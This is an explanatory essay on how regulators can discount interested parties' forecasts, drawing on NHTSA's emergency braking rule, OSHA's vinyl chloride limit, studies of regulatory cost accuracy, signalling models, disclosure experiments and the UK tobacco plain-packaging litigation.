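The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider, relying heavily on the agency's own tests. No car in NHTSA's 2020 research had met every requirement. Among the 2023 models, one avoided contact at each speed and in each scenario but failed some runs of the hardest test. Petitioners asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6 miles per hour and to let a car pass if it succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven.

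The number of runs substantially affects the cost. If a car avoids the target 98 percent of the time and faces 20 tests, once each, its chance of passing all of them is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. A manufacturer that wants to be nearly certain of passing has to build a system that performs well beyond the standard.

NHTSA rejected both requests in its 2024 reply to the petitions, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*. The successful 2023 car had a below-average price, and its makers hadn't designed it to meet the new standard. The systems were also improving quickly. In the Insurance Institute's test with a stationary target at 70 kilometres per hour, the share of vehicles that avoided the target on every run rose from 10 percent of 2023 models to 56 percent of 2024 models. NHTSA added that the law lets it issue "technology-forcing"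 standards, which require companies to develop something new, so it didn't need a current car that passed everything.

NHTSA had also found in brake tests that nearly all the cars it examined braked much better than an older standard required. The Alliance objected that those tests used a human driver, and so couldn't show whether a car's sensors would detect the danger in time. NHTSA accepted that the tests might not show exactly how a car would brake automatically, but it had used them mainly to show that the brakes were strong enough, and it had separate tests of complete systems.

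On this evidence, NHTSA had a good answer to the claim that the standard was impossible, but a weaker one to the claim that the whole fleet couldn't meet it by 2029. The rapid improvement came in tests at 70 kilometres per hour, but the standard goes up to 100. A car needs about twice the distance to stop from 100 as from 70, so it has to recognise the obstacle from much further away.

In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in the D.C. Circuit. Its press release announcing the suit, *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), calls the technology "game-changing" while asking for the rule's repeal. In February the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

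On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to September 2031. The title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* is misleading, because the agency still has to take comments and issue a final rule. Until it does, the 2029 deadline stands. The lawsuit is still pending. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA* quotes the agency's concern that manufacturers might be unable to certify, and therefore sell, some vehicles.

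The head of the Alliance welcomed the proposal but wanted substantial changes to the standard. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that called the delay unnecessary. The group found it especially puzzling because the government was speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

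The 2025 test results give the carmakers' forecast some support, but less than they might seem to. Manufacturers had four more years to improve the systems, and they partly control how fast the systems improve. A company that expects the government to delay or weaken a rule has less reason to spend money on meeting it, and its slow progress will then look like proof that the rule was too ambitious. NHTSA could ask each company for its development plans and test results since 2024 to help distinguish companies that tried and failed from those that waited.

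### Vinyl chloride

Factories turn vinyl chloride, a gas, into the plastic PVC. By early 1975, 13 workers who had handled the gas had died of a rare liver cancer, and rats exposed to 50 parts per million in experiments had developed cancer. In 1974 OSHA lowered its permanent limit from 500 parts per million to an average of 1 over an eight-hour shift.

Manufacturers told the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the record contained no evidence that they could meet the new limit. They predicted that workers would have to wear respirators all the time, which would make the plants unsafe to run. OSHA's own consultant had also argued that 1 part per million was infeasible.

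The court upheld the limit in January 1975. The judges noted that the companies had made similar predictions about an emergency limit of 50 parts per million, then greatly improved their plants within weeks (Second Circuit, 1975). They wrote that the companies needed "more faith in their own technological potentialities". The court was roughly adjusting the companies' forecast for their record, although that record was only one earlier prediction. *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) criticised the court for giving feasibility so little attention. The criticism seems fair, since a company that can cut exposure to 50 parts per million can't necessarily cut it to 1.

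The companies did meet the limit, and for much less than expected. Harrington and colleagues report two comparisons of predicted and actual costs. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency that served Congress, considered the $1 billion total from OSHA's technical consultant the most credible forecast. It estimated that the companies actually spent $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter as much. A separate Wharton School study estimated compliance costs at around $20 million a year, while OSHA's consultant had expected even weaker limits to cost around $100 million a year.

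Much of the saving came from a process, not included in any of the forecasts, that strips leftover vinyl chloride out of the plastic. A company brought it to market within a year of the rule, and it improved production while reducing workers' exposure.

The billion-dollar cost forecast for vinyl chloride came from OSHA's side, although people often cite the case as an example of industry exaggerating costs. The industry wrongly claimed technical impossibility, so a record of its predictions should include that claim but not the billion-dollar forecast.

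### What larger comparisons found

Vinyl chloride is only one case, and larger comparisons better show how often forecasts are wrong. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 28 rules. Total costs were below the forecast for 14 rules and above it for only three. The researchers used forecasts by government agencies because they expected companies to exaggerate for strategic reasons. Their result therefore reflects the accuracy of regulators' forecasts, though regulators get much of their data from industry.

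An earlier version of the study, from 1999, describes the individual rules and generally counts a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25 percent of it. The table gives some of the cases, and its last column divides actual cost by predicted cost, as in the worked example.

| Rule | Who made the forecast | Predicted | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, total | OSHA's consultant | $1 billion | $228–278 million | 0.23–0.28 |
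| Cotton dust in textile mills, per year | OSHA | $280 million | $83 million | 0.30 |
| Formaldehyde in foundries, per year | OSHA | $11.4 million | $6.0 million | 0.53 |
| Lead in workplaces, capital costs | OSHA | $150 million | $20 million | 0.13 |
| California low-emission vehicles, per car | State regulator, 1994 | $114 | $83 | 0.73 |
| California low-emission vehicles, per car | Industry | $788 | $83 | 0.11 |

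A low ratio of actual to predicted cost doesn't always mean that a rule was a bargain, because companies sometimes spend less by providing less protection. OSHA expected lead smelters and similar plants to install equipment to clean the air. The plants relied largely on respirators and hygiene instead, and in 1994 the lead in the air was still above the limit. Under OSHA's coke oven rule, three steel companies spent $5 million to $7 million rather than the predicted $91 million, largely because they didn't fully comply.

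This helps explain a second, less often quoted finding by Harrington and colleagues, that EPA and OSHA underestimated the cost of each *unit* of pollution removed about as often as they overestimated it. Many errors in total cost came from misjudging how much pollution there was or how much the rule would remove. In those cases the agencies had often overestimated the benefits too. A regulator that cuts a cost forecast for this reason should also cut its benefit forecast.

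New technology was another common reason for overestimates. In 1986, for example, nobody had a commercial process for making the refrigerant HFC-134a, yet from 1991 most new American cars used it in their air conditioners in place of a CFC. People affected by rules also adapt in simpler ways. When the US government set a limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, it relied on an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. They had to destroy only three because they took precautions.

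Rule-making also pushes agencies' cost forecasts upwards. Companies complain when an agency's estimate is too low, and the agency corrects it, but hardly anyone complains when it is too high. Agencies that expect a lawsuit may deliberately estimate the most that a rule could cost. Agencies also tend to soften rules late in the process, and they don't always update their estimates to match.

Some cost forecasts were too low. NHTSA's rule for a third, high-mounted brake light cost about twice what the agency had predicted. The researchers left this rule out of their count because they were studying environmental and workplace rules. The example is a reason for caution in applying a correction based on factory rules to car rules.

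### Comparing industry's forecasts with the agencies'

There is less evidence on industry's own forecasts, but it suggests that they run higher than the agencies'. A consulting firm's 1980 study found that EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26 percent too low to 156 percent too high, and that industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In the California case, industry's forecast was more than nine times the actual cost, while the regulator's was about 37 percent too high. However, the regulator measured the "actual" cost with its own survey, so this was not an independent check of its forecast.

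Anderson and Sherwood (2002), who worked at EPA, compared forecasts for fuel and vehicle pollution rules with the price changes that followed. Forecasts from EPA and other organisations tended to be too high, and EPA's were the closest. Prices are easier to observe than costs, but they are an imperfect substitute. A carmaker may absorb some of the cost of a rule or recover it on another model, and car prices also change with features unrelated to the rule.

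Critics of industry probably cite the 1990 law on acid rain, which let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, more than any other example. Early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 a ton, and permits later sold for about $150. Harrington and colleagues cite an economist who thought the fair comparison was between a forecast of about $250 and a price of about $125, which would make the forecast twice the actual price rather than ten times. They also note that people had used the $1,500 figure as evidence that the *government* overestimated costs.

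### Why the record may be misleading

All these comparisons leave out rules that never took effect. If an industry predicts ruin and the agency drops the rule, nobody finds out whether the prediction was true. Agencies presumably drop some rules that would have been ruinous, so the surviving rules will make industry's forecasts look worse than they were. The same can happen when an agency weakens a rule in response to comments. A forecast may have been accurate for the original proposal, but researchers then compare it with the cost of the milder rule.

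Delay can also lower the cost of compliance, so a company that protests, wins a delay and then complies cheaply hasn't necessarily exaggerated. Chemical companies worked hard on substitutes for CFCs during the two years the government took to develop its rule. If the rule had applied immediately, the cost might have been closer to the early forecasts.

The choice of which rules to study matters too. In the 1999 version of Harrington and colleagues' study, eight of the 25 rules used economic incentives such as tradable permits, although such rules are a tiny fraction of all regulation. Agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of the eight. The researchers themselves worried that they had selected rules that were especially prone to overestimates. (EPA partly funded the work, and one of the three was on leave from a senior job there. Their results are only partly convenient for EPA, since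 they also suggest that it exaggerates benefits.)

Figures for actual costs aren't neutral either, because they often come from the companies. A company still fighting a rule might count every new machine as a compliance cost, including machines it would have bought anyway. Textile mills, for instance, modernised in the 1980s to compete with foreign producers, and this also reduced cotton dust, so someone has to decide how much of the spending to attribute to the rule. Company figures are more convincing when they are low. The steel companies' figures came from a survey for the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, which had no obvious reason to make regulation look cheap.

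More recent work has confirmed that regulators tend to overestimate costs, but has not measured the tendency much more precisely. Ten surveys of case studies, covering different agencies and periods, all found that regulators' forecasts were too high in most cases. In the 2010s, EPA's economists reexamined several of the agency's rules, including a limit on arsenic in drinking water, and found some signs of overestimates but too little data for a firm conclusion. EPA also decided that it had overestimated the cost of its rule on mercury from power plants. In *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, Farber comments on that reappraisal and warns that estimates of benefits can be uncertain for a related reason, because some of the improvement may happen without the rule.

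Agencies could improve the record by routinely measuring costs after rules take effect, but they seldom do. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) notes that every administration since President Carter's has urged agencies to reassess existing rules, and that the resulting reviews rarely recalculate costs and benefits. Farber suggests relying less on forecasts by including in a rule an exemption that applies if costs turn out much higher than expected, and a requirement that tightens automatically if they turn out much lower. This would protect companies whose warnings were correct and reduce what companies could gain by exaggerating.

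## Working out how large the discount should be

A regulator with a record of an industry's past forecasts can correct its next forecast, but many witnesses have no such record, and many never give a number. A trade association may say only that a rule would ruin its members. The regulator can use probability theory to work out how far that statement should change its mind.

### What the witness would have said anyway

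Testimony should change a regulator's belief only as far as the witness would have spoken differently had the facts been different. If a company calls every proposed rule ruinous, the regulator learns nothing when the company calls this one ruinous, even if that happens to be true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the rule is ruinous ÷ chance of the statement if it is not)

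In an illustration with invented numbers, a regulator initially thinks a rule has a 30 percent chance of being ruinous, so that 300 of every 1,000 rules like it would be. An interested witness calls 95 percent of the ruinous rules ruinous, along with 80 percent of the others. A disinterested witness, who sometimes misses a problem but has no reason to invent one, calls 80 percent of the ruinous rules ruinous, along with 10 percent of the others.

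| Witness and statement | Ruinous rules that get this statement (of 300) | Other rules that get it (of 700) | Chance that the rule is ruinous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested, "ruinous" | 285 | 560 | 34% |
| Disinterested, "ruinous" | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| Interested, "affordable" | 15 | 140 | 10% |
| Disinterested, "affordable" | 60 | 630 | 9% |

When the interested witness says "ruinous", the regulator's belief should rise only from 30 to 34 percent, because 560 of the 845 warnings are false alarms. The same word from the disinterested witness should raise it to 77 percent.

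If the interested witness says "affordable", belief should fall to about 10 percent, a much bigger change than the warning produced, because the witness hardly ever says this about a rule that would ruin it. A statement against interest deserves more belief than the same witness's self-serving claims, but not necessarily more than a neutral person's word. In this example, "affordable" is no more convincing from the interested witness than from the disinterested one. The regulator should also check that the statement really is against interest, since a large manufacturer may call a rule affordable because it would bankrupt smaller rivals.

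A witness's claim that a rule would be ruinous would only be evidence that the rule is affordable if the witness were more likely to say this about an affordable rule than about a ruinous one.

In practice nobody knows these percentages exactly. The false-alarm rate matters most. If the interested witness said "ruinous" about 50 percent of affordable rules instead of 80, the warning would raise the regulator's estimate that the rule is ruinous to 45 percent, and at 20 percent it would raise it to 67. A regulator can estimate the false-alarm rate from what the witness said about earlier rules that took effect and turned out to be affordable. It is harder to learn how often the witness warns about rules that really are ruinous, since agencies tend to drop such rules. That matters little here, because with false alarms at 80 percent, any rate from 85 to 100 percent puts the regulator's estimate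 between 31 and 35 percent.

The number of witnesses can also mislead. If ten companies with the same rates each said "ruinous" after reaching that view independently, the chance would rise to about 70 percent, but if all ten were repeating one estimate from their trade association, the chance should stay at 34 percent.

### Claims that the regulator can't verify

The calculation treats a witness's habits as fixed, but witnesses adapt to how the regulator weighs their testimony. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most economic models of this behavior fall into two groups. In one group, people can withhold information but can't lie about it, while in the other they can say whatever they like.

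*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender who can say anything without penalty and a receiver who cannot verify it before making a decision that affects them both. It shows that a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will reveal, at best, which of several ranges the truth lies in.

In a standard example, a rule could cost anything from nothing to $1 billion, with every figure equally likely. The regulator wants an accurate estimate, and the company wants the estimate to exceed the true cost by some fraction *b* of a billion dollars. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the estimate it wants. The number of ranges the company can credibly distinguish is then the largest whole number *N* for which

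2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1

If the company wants an estimate $100 million too high, *b* is 0.1 and *N* is 2. It can credibly say only whether the cost is below or above $300 million, and the regulator will take the middle of that range, $150 million or $650 million. A company whose true cost is exactly $300 million would like the regulator to believe $400 million, which is equally far from both estimates, so it gains nothing by lying. Companies with lower costs prefer the lower estimate, and those with higher costs prefer the higher one. The lower range is narrower, so an admission that a rule is cheap is more informative than a complaint that it is expensive.

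With a bias of $10 million, the company can credibly distinguish seven ranges. With a bias of $250 million or more, it can't distinguish any, and the regulator should ignore what it says.

Crawford and Sobel assume that the sender faces no penalty for lying and that the receiver knows how their interests differ. Regulators often don't know this, so they need to ask about funding first. They can also make lying harder. In *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, Sanchirico models evidence that is easier or harder for a company to produce depending on how it has behaved. For example, a carmaker that tried to meet a braking standard and failed can easily hand over its test records, while one that never tried would have to invent them.

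### Evidence that the company can withhold but not fake

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied evidence that a decision-maker can verify. A company may keep such evidence to itself, so a sceptical regulator should assume that whatever the company left out would have hurt its case. If the company wants the regulator to believe that costs are high, the rule is

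estimate = the lowest cost consistent with what the company has proved

Suppose that a rule will cost a company $100, $200, $300, $400 or $500 million, and that its accounts would prove the amount. A company facing $500 million will show its accounts. The regulator can then infer that a silent company faces at most $400 million, so a company facing $400 million will show its accounts too. The same reasoning applies to $300 million and $200 million. Only a company facing $100 million has no reason to show its accounts, and the regulator can work out its cost from its silence.

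This works without a rival witness, but Milgrom and Roberts assume a regulator who reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the company's preferences. The regulator must also know that the company has the evidence. OSHA couldn't draw any conclusion from the chromium makers' silence about their four-plant study because it didn't know the study existed.

A regulator can estimate how much a company's silence should count even without knowing whether the company has a study. Suppose the regulator sees a 30 percent chance that a chemical is harmful and a 70 percent chance that its maker has a conclusive study, which the maker would release only if the result was reassuring. If the maker releases nothing, the chance of harm rises to 59 percent. If the chance that the maker had a study were only 10 percent, the chance of harm would rise to 32 percent. If a registry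 proved that the study existed and the maker still released nothing, harm would be certain. A public list of studies is therefore useful even to a regulator who can't force companies to release the results.

### Opposing advocates, and when competition fails

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares two ways of gathering evidence, using either a single neutral investigator or two advocates who want opposite decisions. In a simple version of the model, there may be evidence for a rule and evidence against it. Looking for either takes effort and succeeds with probability *x*. The decision-maker acts if all the evidence points one way, and otherwise leaves things as they are. The neutral investigator earns a reward if the decision-maker acts in either direction, while each advocate earns one only if the decision-maker acts in her favor.

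An advocate who doesn't search can't win. If she does, her chance of winning is *x*(1 − *x*), the probability that she finds something and her opponent doesn't. The neutral investigator who has searched one side already has a chance *x* of a reward. Searching the other side as well adds less, because the new evidence may cancel out the old:

*x*(1 − *x*) for an advocate's search, against *x*(1 − 2*x*) for the neutral investigator's second search

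If *x* is 0.4, the advocate's effort adds 24 percentage points to her chance of a reward, while the neutral investigator's second search adds only 8, so the investigator may well stop after the first. This is an argument for welcoming interested witnesses on both sides of a rule, since each has a strong reason to look for evidence that hurts the other's case. The argument holds only if both sides have the means to search and the regulator can verify what they find.

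Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition can make up for a regulator's lack of sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides. But a party can reveal only the information it can obtain. The chromium makers' opponents obtained the four-plant report only by luck, and too late for OSHA's deadline.

Competition also fails if nobody can afford to argue one side. A few companies may bear most of a rule's cost and each be able to pay for experts, while the people the rule would protect are numerous, scattered and mostly unaware of the proceeding. Witnesses who look independent may also have hidden financial ties, and Bertrand and colleagues show that competition between interests fails in that case too.

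Even when competition between parties is honest, a regulator can misuse it by splitting the difference between their estimates. For California's low-emission cars, the midpoint between the regulator's forecast and the industry's was $451 a car, more than five times the cost the state later measured. Anyone who expects the regulator to do this also has a reason to start with an extreme figure.

### Experiments with disclosed conflicts

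In the models, the listener knows how to use information about a witness's motives. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to guess the value of coins in jars.

Each of the 147 students was either an adviser or an estimator. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's written suggestion and made a guess. The researchers paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others for how far the estimator guessed too high, and they revealed this conflict to only some of the estimators. Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, his doctoral dissertation of the same title, gives the averages:

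| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

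Disclosure made the estimators less accurate. Advisers with a conflict inflated their suggestions by another $4 when they knew that the estimator would learn of the conflict. Estimators who were warned moved further from the advice, but by less than $2.50, and that difference could have been due to chance. Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerated partly to offset the discount they expected, and partly because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned, an effect the researchers called "moral licensing".

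Cain acknowledges a flaw in the experiment. The jars held $18.16 on average, and students generally guessed too low, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. An estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, although individual guesses varied widely.

A follow-up with 261 people avoided this problem. Estimators judged the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, keeping the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after a disclosure, which improved their accuracy, but disclosure still affected each side's earnings much as before.

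People may find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another test, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after suggesting a figure 50 percent too high or too low. They warned some students that the person who supplied the figure wanted their answers to be too high, or too low. The suggested figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

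In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) review other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt let advisers build up a reputation and gave recipients feedback, and Church and Kuang let recipients punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so a suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. In the original experiments the range was wide, so an adviser could give a high figure in apparent good faith.

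Cain was defending his own earlier work, but anyone can compare the designs, and the distinction is useful to regulators. A claim about last year's sales is like the narrow range, because a false figure can embarrass the witness later, while a forecast of what a rule will cost is more like the wide range.

In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a newer version of the coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They too conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. A regulator can't rely on such competition, because a trade association works for its members and loses no business when an agency stops trusting it.

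None of these experiments tested officials, who have months to read a submission and staff to help them. That should make them better at discounting than a student with ten seconds to look at a jar, but it doesn't stop witnesses from exaggerating.

### Doctors reading industry-funded trials

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) found that doctors heavily discounted trials funded by drug companies. The researchers gave 269 American specialists in internal medicine summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs. The trials had strong, medium or weak methods. Each summary said that the trial was funded by a drug company or by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or mentioned no funder.

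The doctors could tell good methods from bad. But when the summary named a drug company as the funder, the odds that they would prescribe the drug were 32 percent lower than when it named no funder, and about half what they were for an NIH trial. Moving from medium to weak methods lowered the odds by 36 percent, only slightly more than naming a company did. According to the researchers' account in MDedge, a medical news service, the doctors discounted company funding to a similar extent in strong and weak trials.

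Two later experiments didn't find this effect. In *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014) showed each of 354 French general practitioners a summary of one of 75 real industry-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence was 0.2 points higher when the summary named the funder and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' conflicts of interest. Both differences could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the doctors may still have applied a small discount.

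In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019), Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues gave 395 Dutch psychiatrists a summary of an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. The psychiatrists rated its credibility at an average of 4.64 out of 10 with industry funding and 4.76 without, which is no clear difference. They found a favourable result less credible than an unfavourable one (4.29 against 5.10), but they were no more sceptical of a favourable result when a company had funded the trial. Yet when asked directly whether a drug company can influence a study's results, they agreed strongly, averaging 8 out of 10.

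The studies' designs may explain why their results disagree. The doctors in Kesselheim's study knew it was about funding, and each read three summaries with different funders. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and didn't know what the researchers were testing. Readers may discount heavily when something draws their attention to the funder but otherwise forget to, even if they believe funding matters. If officials behave the same way, the weight they give a study could depend on whether someone happened to mention its sponsor at a meeting. They could avoid this by recording the discount they apply to each study and the reason for it.

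### Counting the same stake twice

A financial stake is a reason to worry that a witness may have distorted the evidence. If a regulator checks and finds that the witness didn't, the discount should shrink. A regulator who still applies the full discount is counting the stake against the evidence twice, first by requiring the check and then by ignoring its result.

Suppose a regulator thinks a chemical is equally likely to be harmful or safe. An honest study would report "no harm" for 90 percent of safe chemicals and 20 percent of harmful ones. A manufacturer whose study finds harm will report "no harm" half the time. The regulator now receives a study from the manufacturer that reports no harm.

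| What the regulator knows | Chance that the chemical is harmful |
|---|---|
| Nobody has checked the study | 39% |
| It passed an audit that catches half of all alterations | 30% |
| It passed an audit that catches every alteration | 18% |
| An honest, disinterested laboratory did the study | 18% |

After a perfect audit, the company's study deserves as much weight as the independent laboratory's. A regulator that still put the chance of harm at 39 percent would be discounting the study for bias it had already ruled out.

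Real audits are never perfect, so people disagree about whether Kesselheim's doctors were right. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of NEJM, which published the study, argued that doctors should judge a trial by the quality of its full report. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, took the doctors' side because even a full article leaves out many of the researchers' decisions, so a company's trial can look well run and still mislead. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* accepts that some discount is rational if hidden problems, such as unpublished results, are more common in industry-funded work, but notes that well-known scandals can't establish how much more common they are.

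The blog's argument can justify discounting a strong trial as much as a weak one, because blinding the patients and following them for longer doesn't reveal another trial the company has hidden. The discount should shrink when someone removes the particular risk behind it, for instance by comparing the company's trials with a registry. None of the three experiments varied whether outsiders had audited the data, so they can't show whether an audit would have changed the doctors' discount.

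But the doctors in Kesselheim's study did make one identifiable mistake. They rated the *methods* as less rigorous when a company had paid for the research, even though the descriptions of the methods were the same. A reviewer who lowers a study's score for methods because of its funder, and then lowers confidence in the result for the same reason, counts the funder's stake twice without noticing. One safeguard is to have someone who doesn't know who funded the study rate the methods first. The regulator can then consider the stake only when judging what it couldn't check.

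## Giving reasons for a discount that a court will accept: tobacco

A regulator that gives a company's evidence less weight may have to defend that choice to a judge. The UK government had to do so after it gave only "limited" weight to the tobacco industry's expert evidence on cigarette packaging, and four of the world's largest tobacco companies sued.

Parliament approved the rules in March 2015, after public consultations in 2012 and 2014. Companies now have to sell cigarettes in drab brown packs without logos, and can print the brand name only in a set typeface and size. The companies disputed whether plain packs would reduce smoking, but not that smoking kills. The government relied mostly on surveys and experiments in which people found plain packs less appealing and took more notice of the health warnings. The companies predicted that smokers would stop caring about brands, switch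 to cheaper ones and smoke more. Australia had introduced plain packs only in December 2012, so there was little experience to settle the argument.

In the High Court's judgment in *British American Tobacco v Secretary of State for Health* (2016), Mr Justice Green devoted more than a hundred of the judgment's 1,000 paragraphs to how much weight the companies' evidence deserved.

### Sorting the evidence that the companies cited

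British American Tobacco (BAT), Japan Tobacco International (JTI), Philip Morris and Imperial Tobacco sent the 2012 consultation 1,521 pages between them. In a 2014 paper that Green quoted in the High Court, Jenny Hatchard and four colleagues listed every piece of research in those pages and sorted it by relevance, independence and peer review. The table shows how many pieces were left after each step.

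| Research that the companies cited | Items left |
|---|---|
| All of it | 143 |
| Cited on whether plain packs would benefit public health | 88 |
| Used to support the claim that plain packs wouldn't work | 77 |
| Actually about plain packaging | 17 |
| With no connection to the tobacco industry | 3 |
| Published in a peer-reviewed journal | 0 |

The government had its own review of the research, by a team at the University of Stirling. It covered 37 studies of plain packaging. None was connected to the industry, and 21 had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

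The biggest cut, from 77 items to 17, did not depend on who funded the research. Many of the 60 items removed were independent, peer-reviewed studies of why young people start smoking, but they didn't examine packaging. The companies therefore cited good research on a related question but much weaker research on packaging, which the government was asking about. An official who only counted the peer-reviewed papers in the footnotes would have missed this difference.

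The companies called the paper illogical, saying its measure of quality didn't measure quality. They had a point, since a study can be correct even if a tobacco company paid for it and no journal reviewed it. The counts can't show that any of the 17 items was wrong, but they do show that people outside the industry had examined little of the companies' case.

### Checking what the companies said about other people's studies

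The same research group then compared the companies' descriptions of published studies with the studies themselves. In *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation*, Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues (2014) looked at the parts of two main submissions that dealt with whether plain packs would work. They found 28 misleading uses of sources in 15 pages from BAT and 13 in 26 pages from JTI.

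Some of the examples are hard to excuse:

- BAT reported that none of the main reasons people gave for quitting smoking involved packaging. The survey hadn't offered packaging as an answer.
- BAT wrote that researchers who tracked eye movements had concluded that daily smokers looked at health warnings more on branded packs than on plain ones. The researchers had concluded that plain packs made no difference to daily smokers and drew more attention to the warnings among non-smokers and light smokers.
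- JTI quoted the Stirling review's statement that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed". The sentence went on to say that the findings tended to support a deterrent effect on smoking.

Others are weaker. BAT had written that the Department of Health "concluded" in 2008 that the research was speculative, when the department had only listed this among the possible disadvantages of plain packs. The companies replied that the quotation was accurate and that Ulucanlar and colleagues were being pedantic. They also complained that the researchers had selected only a few pages. The researchers did choose their pages by topic, so nobody can use their counts to estimate the error rate in the full submissions. But those pages contained the companies' main argument.

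Checking citations is slow. One full-time researcher needed 26 working days to analyse 105 pages, including some from the companies' expert reports. At that speed, analysing half of the four companies' pages would take more than eight months, and the consultation drew over 2,400 other detailed responses. A regulator could instead check a random sample of citations from every large submission, including submissions that support the rule. It could then publish the error rates and ask anyone with a high rate to correct the rest of their citations.

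### The government's grounds and the companies' reply

The Department of Health's chief economist told the court that officials had given the industry's expert evidence limited weight because it fell short of good research practice. An official summary, the High Court's *British American Tobacco & others -v- Department of Health* (2016), sets out five grounds:

1. The evidence was partisan.
2. It lacked peer review.
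3. It failed to deal properly with the large body of independent research that contradicted it.
4. It was inconsistent with the companies' own internal research, which they kept hidden.
5. Nobody could verify it.

The companies answered that the government's experts were at least as partisan. The main one, David Hammond, had worked on more than 50 research grants and contracts worth over C$60 million, mainly in tobacco control. According to the companies, six people had co-authored nearly 60 percent of the studies in the Stirling review, and its lead author was reviewing his own work. The government's estimate of how far smoking would fall came from a study that asked 33 tobacco-control experts for their best guesses.

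They also argued that the government's standards didn't suit the subject, because any peer reviewer in such a polarised field would belong to one camp or the other. They said a consultation lasting a few months leaves no time for peer review anyway, and a court case, where experts on both sides scrutinise the calculations, is a tougher test. They thought that who paid for evidence had no bearing on whether it was convincing.

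### How the judge answered

Green accepted part of the complaint about bias. He wrote that payment doesn't by itself make an expert biased, and that a decision-maker can't reject evidence just because a tobacco company commissioned it. He also would not "wholly dismiss" the idea that tobacco-control experts' strong feelings about their cause might influence their opinions, which an earlier government review had called absurd. He thought the companies' description of Hammond as a "tobacco control man" had some merit. But he concluded that if both sides may be biased, the court needs tests that don't depend on trusting either, and should apply them to everyone.

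He doubted that disclosure would be enough. A reader who knows that a company paid for a complex statistical model may still be unable to tell whether the money affected it.

Green rejected the argument that a court could do the job better than peer review. He had nearly 30 expert reports and a seven-day hearing, and he couldn't spend months taking each model apart and rebuilding it. As an example, he cited two studies by Kaul and Wolf, apparently funded by the tobacco industry, which found no sign that plain packs had reduced smoking in Australia. Philip Morris's expert relied on them, but two other researchers, Diethelm and Farley, reworked the data and reached the opposite conclusion. Green wrote that he was not "remotely" able to decide who was right. Diethelm and Farley were reanalysing published work, which is more demanding than a journal's review before publication, so the example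 is a better argument for releasing data than for insisting on a journal's approval.

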